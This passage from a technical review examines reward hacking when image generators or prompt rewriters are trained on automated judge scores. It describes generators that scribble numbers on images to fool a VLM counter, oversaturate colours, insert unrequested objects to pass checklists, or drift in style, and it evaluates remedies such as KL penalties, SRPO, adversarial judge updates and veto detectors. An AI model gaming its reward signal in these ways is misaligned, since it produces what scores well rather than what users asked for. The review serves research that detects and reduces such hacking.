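| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Supervised training only | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Reinforcement learning contributed more than imitation did here, unlike with Promptist. Letting a language model elaborate the prompts without further training made counting worse, and training on the judges' scores fixed the problem. The rewriter also helped two generators it hadn't trained with, raising Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.69 to 0.75 and PixArt-Σ's from 0.54 to 0.62.

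This is good evidence that a rewriter can learn something useful from a judge, even when half of the image reward comes from an ordinary preference model. However, the training prompts follow GenEval's templates, and GenEval can't detect polish, so the rewrites could be adding it along with better layouts. It's also hard to say why RePrompt learned to add layout details while Promptist learned to add "artstation", because they used different rewards and training prompts, and RePrompt, unlike Promptist, never imitated Lexica's users.

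*PromptEnhancer* (2025) trains its rewriter on scores from a judge called AlignEvaluator. The evaluation criteria cover text-image consistency and structural integrity, including relative size, materials, and whether lettering appears where the prompt puts it. Adding a term like "8k" to a prompt would raise the score little under these criteria unless it made the objects clearer.

*PromptRL* (2026) trains the rewriter and the generator in one loop instead of keeping the generator frozen. A higher score can then come from the new wording, the generator's new weights, or the rewriter and generator adapting to each other.

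## Image generators trained on judge scores

Training an image generator can change what it draws for any prompt, whereas a prompt rewriter can only steer a frozen generator. Developers now routinely train generators on human preferences. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) surveys 14 popular generators released since mid-2023 and finds enough information to assess this for ten of them. No developer of these ten had reported such training before May 2025, but all those with public technical reports since August 2025 describe it. Some of this training uses people's choices directly, without a judge that assigns scores.

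### The training loop

In each round of training, the generator produces a batch of images, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the generator's weights. The updated generator then produces the next batch. There are two main ways to compute the update.

The first is the policy gradient, which needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a version for generators that remove noise step by step, and called it DDPO. At each step, the generator has a noisy picture x_t and a prompt c, and it draws the next, slightly cleaner picture x_(t−1) at random from a narrow range. The update follows the average, over many pictures, of

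Σ_t ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c)

Here x_0 is the finished picture and r is its score. The gradient ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make a given step more likely. When a picture gets a high score, training makes every step that led to it more likely, including steps that had nothing to do with the score. The updates from those unrelated steps cancel out over enough pictures.

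Black and colleagues adjust each picture's score before training on it, subtracting the average score for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps training stable but can magnify surface cues. Suppose eight pictures of a dog in a park match the prompt equally well, and a judge scores them between 0.29 and 0.31 depending on how colourful they are. After this scaling, the most colourful picture gets as strong a push as it would if the scores ran from 0 to 1, and the generator learns only about colour from that prompt. A generator that already draws the right objects should be especially prone to this, because its pictures differ mostly in how they look.

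The second way is to pass the judge's gradient back through the picture, as Xu and colleagues did with ImageReward. The chain rule gives the change in each weight that raises the score fastest:

change in score = (effect of each pixel on the score) × (effect of each weight on that pixel)

Backpropagating a judge's score into the image generator requires a judge that the developer can differentiate through. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this also makes reward hacking easier, because each update uses the exact pixel changes that raise the score. Policy gradients depend instead on random variation between pictures, which creates a different problem. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which too much randomness during denoising left noise in the finished picture. A judge may reward that noise as fine texture.

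### A generator that wrote the number instead

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several scores, including one from the LAION aesthetic predictor. Training on that score, with prompts naming 45 common animals, shifted the generator's output from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. They note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. The shift also appeared in pictures of animals and household objects that the training prompts never mentioned.

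The reward for prompt match relied on a VLM, LLaVA, which received each picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and wrote a short description. A language model then measured how similar this description was to the prompt, and that similarity was the reward. The prompts paired an animal with an activity, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator never drew correctly before training. Training on this reward made the pictures match these prompts much better.

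Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have moved towards its training examples, since pictures of animals doing chores are usually cartoons. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, in which case the cartoon style was a surface cue that raised the score.

The clearest hack came from prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. The generator learned to write the number on the picture. One example has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently rewarded the misspelt label even though the number of turtles was wrong. Hwang and colleagues later found that writing the instruction on an image raised the scores of all nine VLM judges they tested, so newer judges may be vulnerable to the same hack. But they added the text by hand, whereas Black and colleagues' generator learned to write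 it through training alone.

Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent this, so they looked at the pictures and kept the last version of the generator from before it began to deteriorate. Stopping early limits the damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that it doesn't remove the cause. A person or another judge also has to notice the deterioration.

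### Four training runs on one generator

Hong and colleagues compared what different judges do to the same generator. They used Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model that builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, and trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a preference model, for which they cite the HPSv2 paper
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
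- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that the pictures looked unreal. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes with the requested object in the middle, and to less variety between pictures. Adding the detector to HPS did not remove the saturation.

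These outcomes fit what each judge can detect. An interesting background doesn't raise a detector's score, and a plain one probably makes the object easier to find. HPS was trained on people's choices between pictures, and people presumably chose many of them partly for their attractive colour.

Hong and colleagues also tracked eight judges' scores during training, including the three used as rewards. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION scores but lowered the scores for containing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on the detector or the ORM had the opposite effect, lowering the HPS and LAION scores. Scores from PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, a VLM judge of both match and quality, did not rise consistently in any run. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

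A fall in another judge's score is only a hint of hacking. HPS may fall in the detector run because the pictures got worse or because they got plainer, and the score alone can't distinguish the two causes. Hong and colleagues therefore put more weight on broken structure, which they could see in pictures from every run. Tennis rackets were bent, limbs appeared twice, and one picture joined a human body to a bear's head.

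It is unclear whether training caused these artefacts. Janus-Pro-1B is a small model and may have drawn bent rackets before this training, and the main gallery of examples doesn't include pictures from the untrained version. Hong and colleagues found that none of the four rewards meaningfully reduced the artefacts. This still counts as hacking if the score rose because of the judge's flaws, but it is a weaker claim than saying that training on the judges' scores caused the artefacts.

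### Can the judges see a bent racket?

To test the judges directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. The two pictures in each pair share a prompt, and people labelled one as clean and the other as having artefacts. A judge gets a point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Judge | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
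|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, a judge guessing at random would usually score within 0.035 of 0.50, so HPS does no better than chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA score far enough below 0.50 that chance is unlikely to explain it. Both take only the picture as input, and the flawed pictures may also have been busier or more colourful, which could have raised their scores.

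The judges in the middle of the table usually miss artefacts rather than prefer them, either because they can't detect them or because their scores are too coarse to register them. Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs, but it favoured the clean picture in 46 of the 59 pairs (78%) that it scored differently. UnifiedReward also favoured the clean picture in 78% of the pairs it separated. Training a generator on such scores does little to reduce artefacts such as bent rackets, though it doesn't encourage them either.

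### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is Hong and colleagues' own judge. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This method is the same as VQAScore's, except that the question doesn't include the prompt. The VLM's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. Hong and colleagues started with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" They used a language model to propose better wordings based on images that the VLM had misjudged, and the best ones went into the next round. One resulting question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

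They needed only about 200 labelled pictures for this. But they don't describe a separate set of pictures for testing, so the accuracy of 0.80 may partly reflect a question tuned to these examples. The effect is probably limited, because one short question can't memorise 200 pictures. It is more worrying that on the pairs with different scores, ArtifactReward was right 81% of the time, hardly more often than Grounding DINO or UnifiedReward. Its advantage comes mostly from giving finer scores. (The pairs on which the other judges tied may have been the harder ones, though, and ArtifactReward had to rank nearly all of them.)

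Hong and colleagues then repeated each training run with ArtifactReward as an extra reward. They also trained Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the generator. The scores in the next table come from WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
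|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS, ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector, ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
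| ORM, ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS, detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector, ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. With HPS on the small generator, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576 while aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Aesthetics was still well above the untrained model's 0.379.

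### Did training on HPS make the pictures worse?

On the small generator, training on HPS alone raised the WISE scores for consistency, realism and aesthetics above those of the untrained model, so by this measure the saturated pictures were a clear improvement. The detector and ORM also raised all three scores. These results are in tension with Hong and colleagues' claim that these runs show pervasive reward hacking.

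The results for the larger generator, Janus-Pro-7B, fit the claim much better. HPS training raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653, but realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. WISE has 1,000 prompts, so if its scores run from 0 to 1, the fall of 0.072 in realism is too large to be noise in the scoring, though the fall in consistency could be. The two generators probably differ because Janus-Pro-1B had so much room to improve that even a flawed judge helped, whereas Janus-Pro-7B already drew fairly realistic pictures, so its realism could fall further.

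Whether the larger generator got worse overall depends on how much each quality counts. WISE combines the three scores as

0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetics

which falls from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, the average would have gone up very slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. So the evidence shows a trade of realism for looks, and people who mainly want attractive pictures might accept it.

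All the WISE scores come from GPT-4o, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators' pictures. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did barely better than chance at telling possible body positions from impossible ones. It is therefore a poor choice for counting doubled limbs, although it may be better at noticing unreal colours. Its scores also conflict with those of the other judges on some runs. Hong and colleagues' training curves show aesthetic scores falling under the detector and ORM, while GPT-4o scored both small generators higher on aesthetics than the untrained one.

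Two other benchmarks give some support. On EvalAlign, which uses a VLM to check whether a picture's content is plausible, HPS training lowered the score slightly for both generators, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854. On the other, scored by two fine-tuned models, the small generator's score rose and the large one's fell, as on WISE. WISE and these two benchmarks are all automated, so they and ArtifactReward could miss the same flaws.

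GPT-4o gave each small generator trained with ArtifactReward a realism score between 0.555 and 0.577, whatever else was in the reward. Its judgments of what looks real therefore seem to match ArtifactReward's closely. People may judge the images the same way, but both VLMs could also be responding to muted colours and tidy scenes. A small blind comparison by people would help settle this.

Hong and colleagues never trained a generator on ArtifactReward alone. Every run also used another judge, for instance one that rewarded colour or recognisable objects. Used alone, ArtifactReward would have an obvious weakness. It does not take the prompt as input, so a photographic image of an empty wall could score well for any prompt because it contains no artefacts. ArtifactReward might also have subtler weaknesses that appear only after thousands of training steps, since HPS also looked fine for the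 first thousand.

### Does a mix of judges help?

A generator that exploits one judge may lose points with another, so many developers combine several judges. In Hong and colleagues' runs, training with HPS and the detector together gave better consistency and realism than either judge alone, on both generators. On the larger generator, training with HPS alone had lowered realism, but adding the detector raised it to 0.570, above the 0.547 measured before training. Adding two more judges, ORM and a model that answers questions about pictures, improved the smaller generator further but the larger one hardly at all.

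A mix of judges can't correct a fault that all of them miss, such as the bent rackets. One judge can also dominate the mix. DanceFlux's reward included CLIP to keep images faithful to the prompt, but the model still tended to ignore requests for unattractive pictures.

The most informative test of mixed rewards comes from Arena, the company that runs the LMArena leaderboard. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator than Janus-Pro. Their main judge is a preference model built on a VLM and trained on about 5 million votes from the leaderboard. While training the judge, they randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% to make it less sensitive to such features. Changes that small are unlikely to remove a preference for strong colour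 if the voters share it.

They compared each trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts from real users. Two VLMs picked the better picture, and a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. For the checklist in the table, another VLM answers yes/no questions about what the prompt asks for.

| Training reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
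| Arena judge | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Checklist | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, at times with object or text checks | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Arena judge and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Arena judge, checklist and a check for unwanted additions | 0.642 | 0.561 |

No single judge produced a clear improvement, even though Ban and colleagues took the best of five versions from each run. With either preference model alone, the reward kept rising while Gemini's faithfulness score fell below 0.5 and kept falling. Aesthetics did not decline in the run with the Arena judge. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a single score lets gains in looks offset losses in faithfulness, as in the invented example of match and polish.

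The checklist alone did worse than either preference model, with washed-out detail and lost styles, similar to the plain scenes from Hong and colleagues' detector. But adding it to a preference model gave a clear gain. The mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP had the worst result, according to Gemini. This was another team's recipe, and its settings may not suit FLUX.2-dev, but it shows that using more judges doesn't always help. All three judges in that mix are built on CLIP, so they probably share many biases. A checklist makes different mistakes from a preference model, and this difference seems to matter more than the number of judges.

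The checklist introduced a new hack. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on the Arena judge and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid horse is easier to recognise than one made of steam, so it presumably helps the image pass a check for whether toys are present. Ban and colleagues therefore added a check for unwanted additions. They applied it only to prompts that leave little room for invention, because applying it everywhere removed backgrounds that users would have liked.

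VLM judges can also push generators towards stronger colour, as HPS did. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used three kinds of VLM score to train an image editor that puts a chosen garment on a photographed person. When the VLM gave one overall mark, the pictures gained saturation and contrast, which risked misrepresenting the garment's colours. Pass/fail questions led instead to blurred fabric, probably because a smooth surface has no pattern to get wrong. Scoring several aspects separately appeared to reduce the hacking, but the editor sometimes altered the background to match the reference picture more closely. The paper based these descriptions on looking through the outputs and gave no count of how often each fault occurred.

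### What companies report about their own generators

Developers of released generators publish little about how their judges were exploited. Ban and colleagues' paper is an exception, although Arena trained other companies' generators. The researchers examined 205 pictures on which their best trained version of FLUX.2-dev had lost to the original model and found two recurring hacks.

The first was garbled writing that nobody had asked for, for example on a napkin. The second was a drift towards photographs. A prompt for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, produced something close to a photo. Training on the LAION predictor's scores had moved Black and colleagues' generator the opposite way, from photographs to drawings, so the look of a hacked image depends on the judge.

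Ban and colleagues then built a detector for each hack. A VLM checks every picture for garbled text. If the prompt asked for a style other than photography, the VLM also checks for the drift by judging whether the picture or one from the original generator looks more like a photograph. If either detector finds a hack, a positive score from the preference model becomes zero, but a negative score stays the same.

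The detectors can therefore take points away but never give them. Ban and colleagues also tried giving extra reward for avoiding the hacks, and Gemini's win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.526 with the Arena judge and from 0.571 to 0.419 with PickScore. They argue that such a reward becomes one more target to exploit. This concern may also apply to ArtifactReward, which gives points for clean pictures. It worked well for Hong and colleagues, but it might work better as a veto.

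The vetoes did not improve the generator overall, since its win rate without them had been 0.642. With the vetoes, it won more often for faithfulness and clean text and less often for composition. Averaging the weights of the two generators raised the win rate to 0.660.

Unlike Hong and colleagues, Ban and colleagues also have human votes. On the live leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which generator made which picture, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 Elo points, up from 1133 for the original. That gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original, a rate between Gemini's estimate and GPT-5.4's. They also trained Ideogram 4, then the highest-ranked open generator, which gained only 20 points, from 1204 to 1224, with a margin of error of 13 points on the new rating.

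The votes show that training on judges can produce pictures people prefer. But the generators trained on a preference model alone were never entered on the leaderboard, so the claim that this training fails rests on judgments by Gemini and GPT-5.4. Their judgments differ on which preference model did more harm to FLUX.2-dev, but agree on Ideogram 4, where every run trained on a preference model alone lost to the original, with win rates from 0.27 to 0.40. Training also made Ideogram 4 worse at rendering text, and Ban and colleagues had to add a separate reward for text rendering.

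The second gap is that the leaderboard supplied both the votes that trained the judge and the votes that tested the result. If its voters favour polish more than they would in their own work, the judge will learn that preference, the generator will learn to produce polished images, and the rating will rise. A test with people who use the images for a practical purpose would be more independent. Arena also has a commercial interest in showing that its votes make good training data.

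Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a more cautious use of judges. The company trained its generator on four judges, one of which is meant to directly penalise pictures that look AI-generated. The other three cover distortion, human preference, and the accuracy of written text. Most of the preference training, 4,000 steps, used pictures that annotators had graded from 1 to 5. Training on the judges' scores for the generator's new pictures lasted only 300 steps, a tenth as long as Hong and colleagues' runs.

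The stated reason for this split is efficiency, but the split also gives the generator less time to learn to exploit the judges' flaws. In a human evaluation with 400 prompts, LongCat-Image scored higher on realism and slightly lower on aesthetics than Qwen-Image, another open generator. The two generators differ in too many ways to attribute either result to the judges.

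## Trials of remedies

Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore surface changes barely altered its scores. Most attempts to prevent reward hacking therefore limit how far training can move the generator from its starting point, change the comparison used to compute the score, or retrain or replace the judge.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

KL regularisation makes the generator pay for drifting away from its original behaviour. Training then maximises the average of

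r(x, c) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the judge's score for picture x and prompt c, π is the generator in training, and π_ref is the original generator. KL is the average of log(π(x|c) / π_ref(x|c)) over the pictures that π makes, and it is zero if the two generators behave identically. The weight β sets how strongly π is penalized for drifting from π_ref. As with prompt rewriters, the best possible generator multiplies each picture's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β).

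A high penalty weight β keeps the generator close to its original behaviour, but it also limits real improvements because the penalty doesn't distinguish them from hacks. Suppose the invented judge's score is match + 0.6 × polish, with independent normal spreads of 0.05 for match and 0.20 for polish. Optimizing this score under the penalty raises average match by 0.05² / β and average polish by 0.6 × 0.20² / β. At β = 0.1 the gains are 0.025 and 0.24, and at β = 0.2 both halve. Polish gains 9.6 times as much as match at any β, so raising β shrinks both gains without shifting the balance toward match.

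A KL penalty can still help if the damage only starts far from the original generator. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the judge and 45 animal names as prompts. Because the probability of a finished picture is hard to compute, the method applies the penalty to the whole denoising path, and the paper proves that this penalty is never smaller than the one on the picture alone. The table compares PRDP with Black and colleagues' DDPO, which has no KL penalty. PickScore is multiplied by 100, the scale most other papers use.

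| Version | Aesthetic score (the reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 21.55 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 19.89 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 20.38 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 21.99 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 22.12 |

Without the penalty, the generator ignored the prompts and drew similar pictures for every animal. With the penalty at β = 10, it kept about half of DDPO's aesthetic gain, and scores from the other two judges, PickScore and HPSv2, did not fall. At β = 1, PickScore rated the pictures above the originals, but HPSv2 rated them below. Deng and colleagues report no human ratings that could show which judge was right.

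Such a strong penalty was also unusual for them, as their listed settings for other runs have a β of 0.00003 or less. HPSv2's scores vary much less than aesthetic scores and so need a smaller β, but that can hardly explain a factor of more than 300,000.

A year later, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, combined the penalty with a second network that looks at a half-finished picture and predicts its final score. At each denoising step, training raises

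V(x_t, c) − η × (x_t − x_t⁰)²

V is the predicted score, x_t is the new generator's picture at that step, and x_t⁰ is the original generator's. They show that shrinking the squared gap is equivalent to shrinking the KL. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward drifting, but the text clearly describes a penalty.)

Dai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward in turn, then scored the results with HPSv2. HPSv2 scores often fell sharply without the penalty, most of all after training on the LAION predictor. They stayed higher with the penalty, but the reward rose more slowly as η increased.

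Dai and colleagues also report that the penalised generator's images stayed closer to the original generator's. The penalty directly enforces this closeness, so the result is little evidence of quality. They did not use human raters, and HPSv2 itself favours strong colour, so its agreement with another preference model is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

In a third comparison, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a KL penalty reduced the gain in reward. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, they trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this kind of generator. Training on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it, an eighth of the gain. When the reward was the accuracy of rendered text, the penalised run kept two thirds of the gain. Mao and colleagues say the penalty's weight is hard to set, because a large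 weight blocks learning and a small one fails to stop the hacking.

A KL penalty also preserves any faults the original generator has, such as drawing waxy skin, because it keeps the trained model close to the original.

### Scoring each image under two descriptions

SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, leaves the judge's weights alone and changes what goes into the reward. It rewards the kind of difference they also use to measure realism, between a picture's scores with "Realistic photo" and with "CG Render" in front of the prompt:

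r = r₁ − r₂ = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

f(x) is the judge's embedding of the picture, and C₁ and C₂ are its embeddings of the prompt with the desired style and with the unwanted one.

Shen and colleagues say that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple pictures, and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. If redness adds the same amount to both scores, it drops out of the difference. Here is an invented example with two pictures of a girl in a forest:

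| Picture | Score with "Realistic photo" | Score with "CG Render" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Natural | 0.28 | 0.26 | +0.02 |

The judge prefers the glossy picture even when the text asks for a realistic photo, but the difference favours the natural one.

Let M be the midpoint of the two text embeddings and D half the difference between them, so that C₁ = M + D and C₂ = M − D. The reward is then 2 f(x) · D, so everything the judge rewards through M cancels out. A bias remains if the judge associates it with one of the style words. For instance, if the judge associates "photo" with film grain, the generator can increase its reward by adding grain.

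The subtraction removes something useful as well. Both texts contain the user's prompt, so most of the reward for matching the prompt is in M too. Shen and colleagues offer another version that keeps it:

r = f(x) · (k C₁ + (1 − k) C₂) = f(x) · C₁ + (k − 1) × f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

When k is above 1, this gives the ordinary score plus extra weight on the style difference. But the ordinary score brings back the shared biases along with the prompt match, and a larger k only reduces their share of the total.

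### The ratings behind the threefold gain

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, and ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated the results. Five annotators graded the results for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent". The table shows the percentage of "excellent" grades. ReFL, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains on a judge's gradient, and DRaFT-LV is a related method.

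| Version | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The paper reports a 3.7-fold increase in realism and a 3.1-fold improvement in aesthetics. These figures are the gains divided by the starting values, so the final rates are 4.7 and 4.1 times the starting rates.

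HPSv2.1 scores did not reflect the improvement. SRPO's pictures had the same average score as the untrained generator's, and ReFL's scored highest of the six versions, although people gave ReFL the lowest overall rating.

Direct-Align is SRPO without the subtraction. It adds known noise to a finished picture so that it can recover the picture in one step from any noise level, which lets training reach the early denoising steps that other gradient methods avoid. In a separate test on 200 prompts, annotators looked for pictures that were too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, and marked the worst as hacked. Training only on the last quarter of the noise levels led to far more hacking than training only on the first quarter. But Direct-Align alone did worse than the untrained generator on all three human ratings, so SRPO's large gain depended on comparing the two styles.

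The size of that gain is less certain. The instructions told annotators to lower the realism grade by one level for each problem "compared to other images". Annotators might therefore have given a FLUX.1-dev image a better grade if they hadn't compared it with a more natural one. The listed problems also included oily surfaces, over-saturated colours and overly simple textures, which closely match the look that SRPO trains against.

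Prompt match probably did not decline much. The GenEval score fell only from 0.678 to 0.665. SRPO also received an overall grade of "excellent" for 29.4% of its pictures, and that grade required an "excellent" for prompt match, including a fully consistent style.

### Removing a style bias or choosing one

SRPO can remove a bias that both texts share, but it substitutes a preference that the developer picks. Swapping "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" reverses the sign of the reward, so the same method would push the generator towards computer graphics. Shen and colleagues present this control as an advantage and use other words to make pictures brighter or darker or to shift them towards comics and concept art.

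This is useful to a company that wants a photographic generator, but it may not serve a user who asks for a 3D render. That user wants the look that SRPO penalises, and the fixed word pair is the same whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues did test style requests, but their tests compared the generator before and after training with style words. A more direct check would be to prompt the version trained for realism to draw computer graphics.

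Words that are rare in the judge's training prompts have a weaker effect, and Shen and colleagues also warn that some words may push training in an unintended direction because the text encoder represents them differently than the developer expects.

### Updating the judge during training

A fixed judge gives the generator unlimited time to find its flaws. Adv-GRPO, from Mao and colleagues, updates the judge as the generator changes. They first made eight reference pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 they were training. When the trained generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, they treat this as a warning of hacking. They then retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to lower

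−log R(reference picture) − log(1 − R(generated picture))

where R is the judge's score. This raises the scores of references and lowers those of new pictures, so a trick that worked earlier stops paying.

Adv-GRPO's final PickScore was almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's (22.78 against 22.82), but human evaluators preferred its image quality in 70.0% of pairwise comparisons. For generators trained to render text, Mao and colleagues instead added similarity to a reference picture to the reward, and evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Twelve evaluators took part, but the size of the study is unclear because the main text reports 12,000 judgements, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three evaluators each, or 300 ratings.

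Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some biases remain. Their PickScore version beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics 72.6% of the time but lost image quality, and the version trained on rendered text lost some aesthetic appeal. The updates therefore reduced the harm from these rewards without eliminating it. They also report in the appendix that the generated pictures scored above the references throughout training. If those scores come from the updated judge, the warning sign described in the paper persisted throughout training.

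For this reason Mao and colleagues also tried replacing the preference model with DINO, a vision model that learned from pictures without captions or human ratings. They kept DINO fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The reward is

R = 0.7 × (score for the whole picture) + 0.3 × (average score for random patches)

The patches let the classifier judge texture, while the whole-picture score covers composition and content.

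Evaluators preferred the generator trained with this reward to the original on quality, aesthetics (72.4% of the time) and prompt match. It also beat the Flow-GRPO generator trained on PickScore on quality 93.5% of the time. Against a version of Stable Diffusion 3 trained to imitate the reference pictures, the DINO version won over 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics. The DINO version's GenEval score also rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

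The method treats Qwen-Image's pictures as the standard for a good picture, so if they are oversaturated, the classifier will learn to reward saturation. Mao and colleagues list "richer color saturation" among the strengths of the pictures made with DINO. People may like this, but then the method hasn't removed a preference for strong colour. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the generator moved towards those styles, so the choice of references steers style much as the choice of words does in SRPO.

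### Giving the judge specialist reports

Another approach is to give a VLM judge better information. Do, Yoon and colleagues, in *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, a paper from a workshop at the computer-vision conference WACV 2026, describe a system called AutoRater. Before the VLM scores a generated picture, other models supply

- a list of the objects they detect
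- a written description of lighting, composition, colour and fidelity
- the share of the picture that shows visible artefacts
- a technical quality score between 0 and 1

The VLM reads these reports along with the picture and the prompt, then writes an analysis and a score. In one example, GPT-4o overrated a picture with blurred, unrealistic detail. The aesthetic description helped it give a lower score, closer to the human rating.

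The table shows agreement with existing human ratings. AIGIQA-30K is a collection of generated images with human scores.

| Judge | Correct pairs, ImageReward data | Correlation, ImageReward data | Correlation, AIGIQA-30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 0.318 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o, all reports | 58.0% | 0.394 | 0.805 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 0.315 | 0.643 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reports | 60.8% | 0.345 | 0.658 |
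| InternVL3-8B | 59.2% | 0.419 | 0.724 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned with reports | 60.5% | 0.467 | 0.853 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 0.452 | 0.782 |

The reports helped when the VLM graded one picture at a time but made little difference when it chose between two. Do and colleagues suggest this is because none of the specialists compares pictures directly. The technical quality score seems to matter more than the aesthetic description, since it was the most useful single report for grading. InternVL3-8B, a small open VLM, improved the most, but it had trained on other examples from the same two collections.

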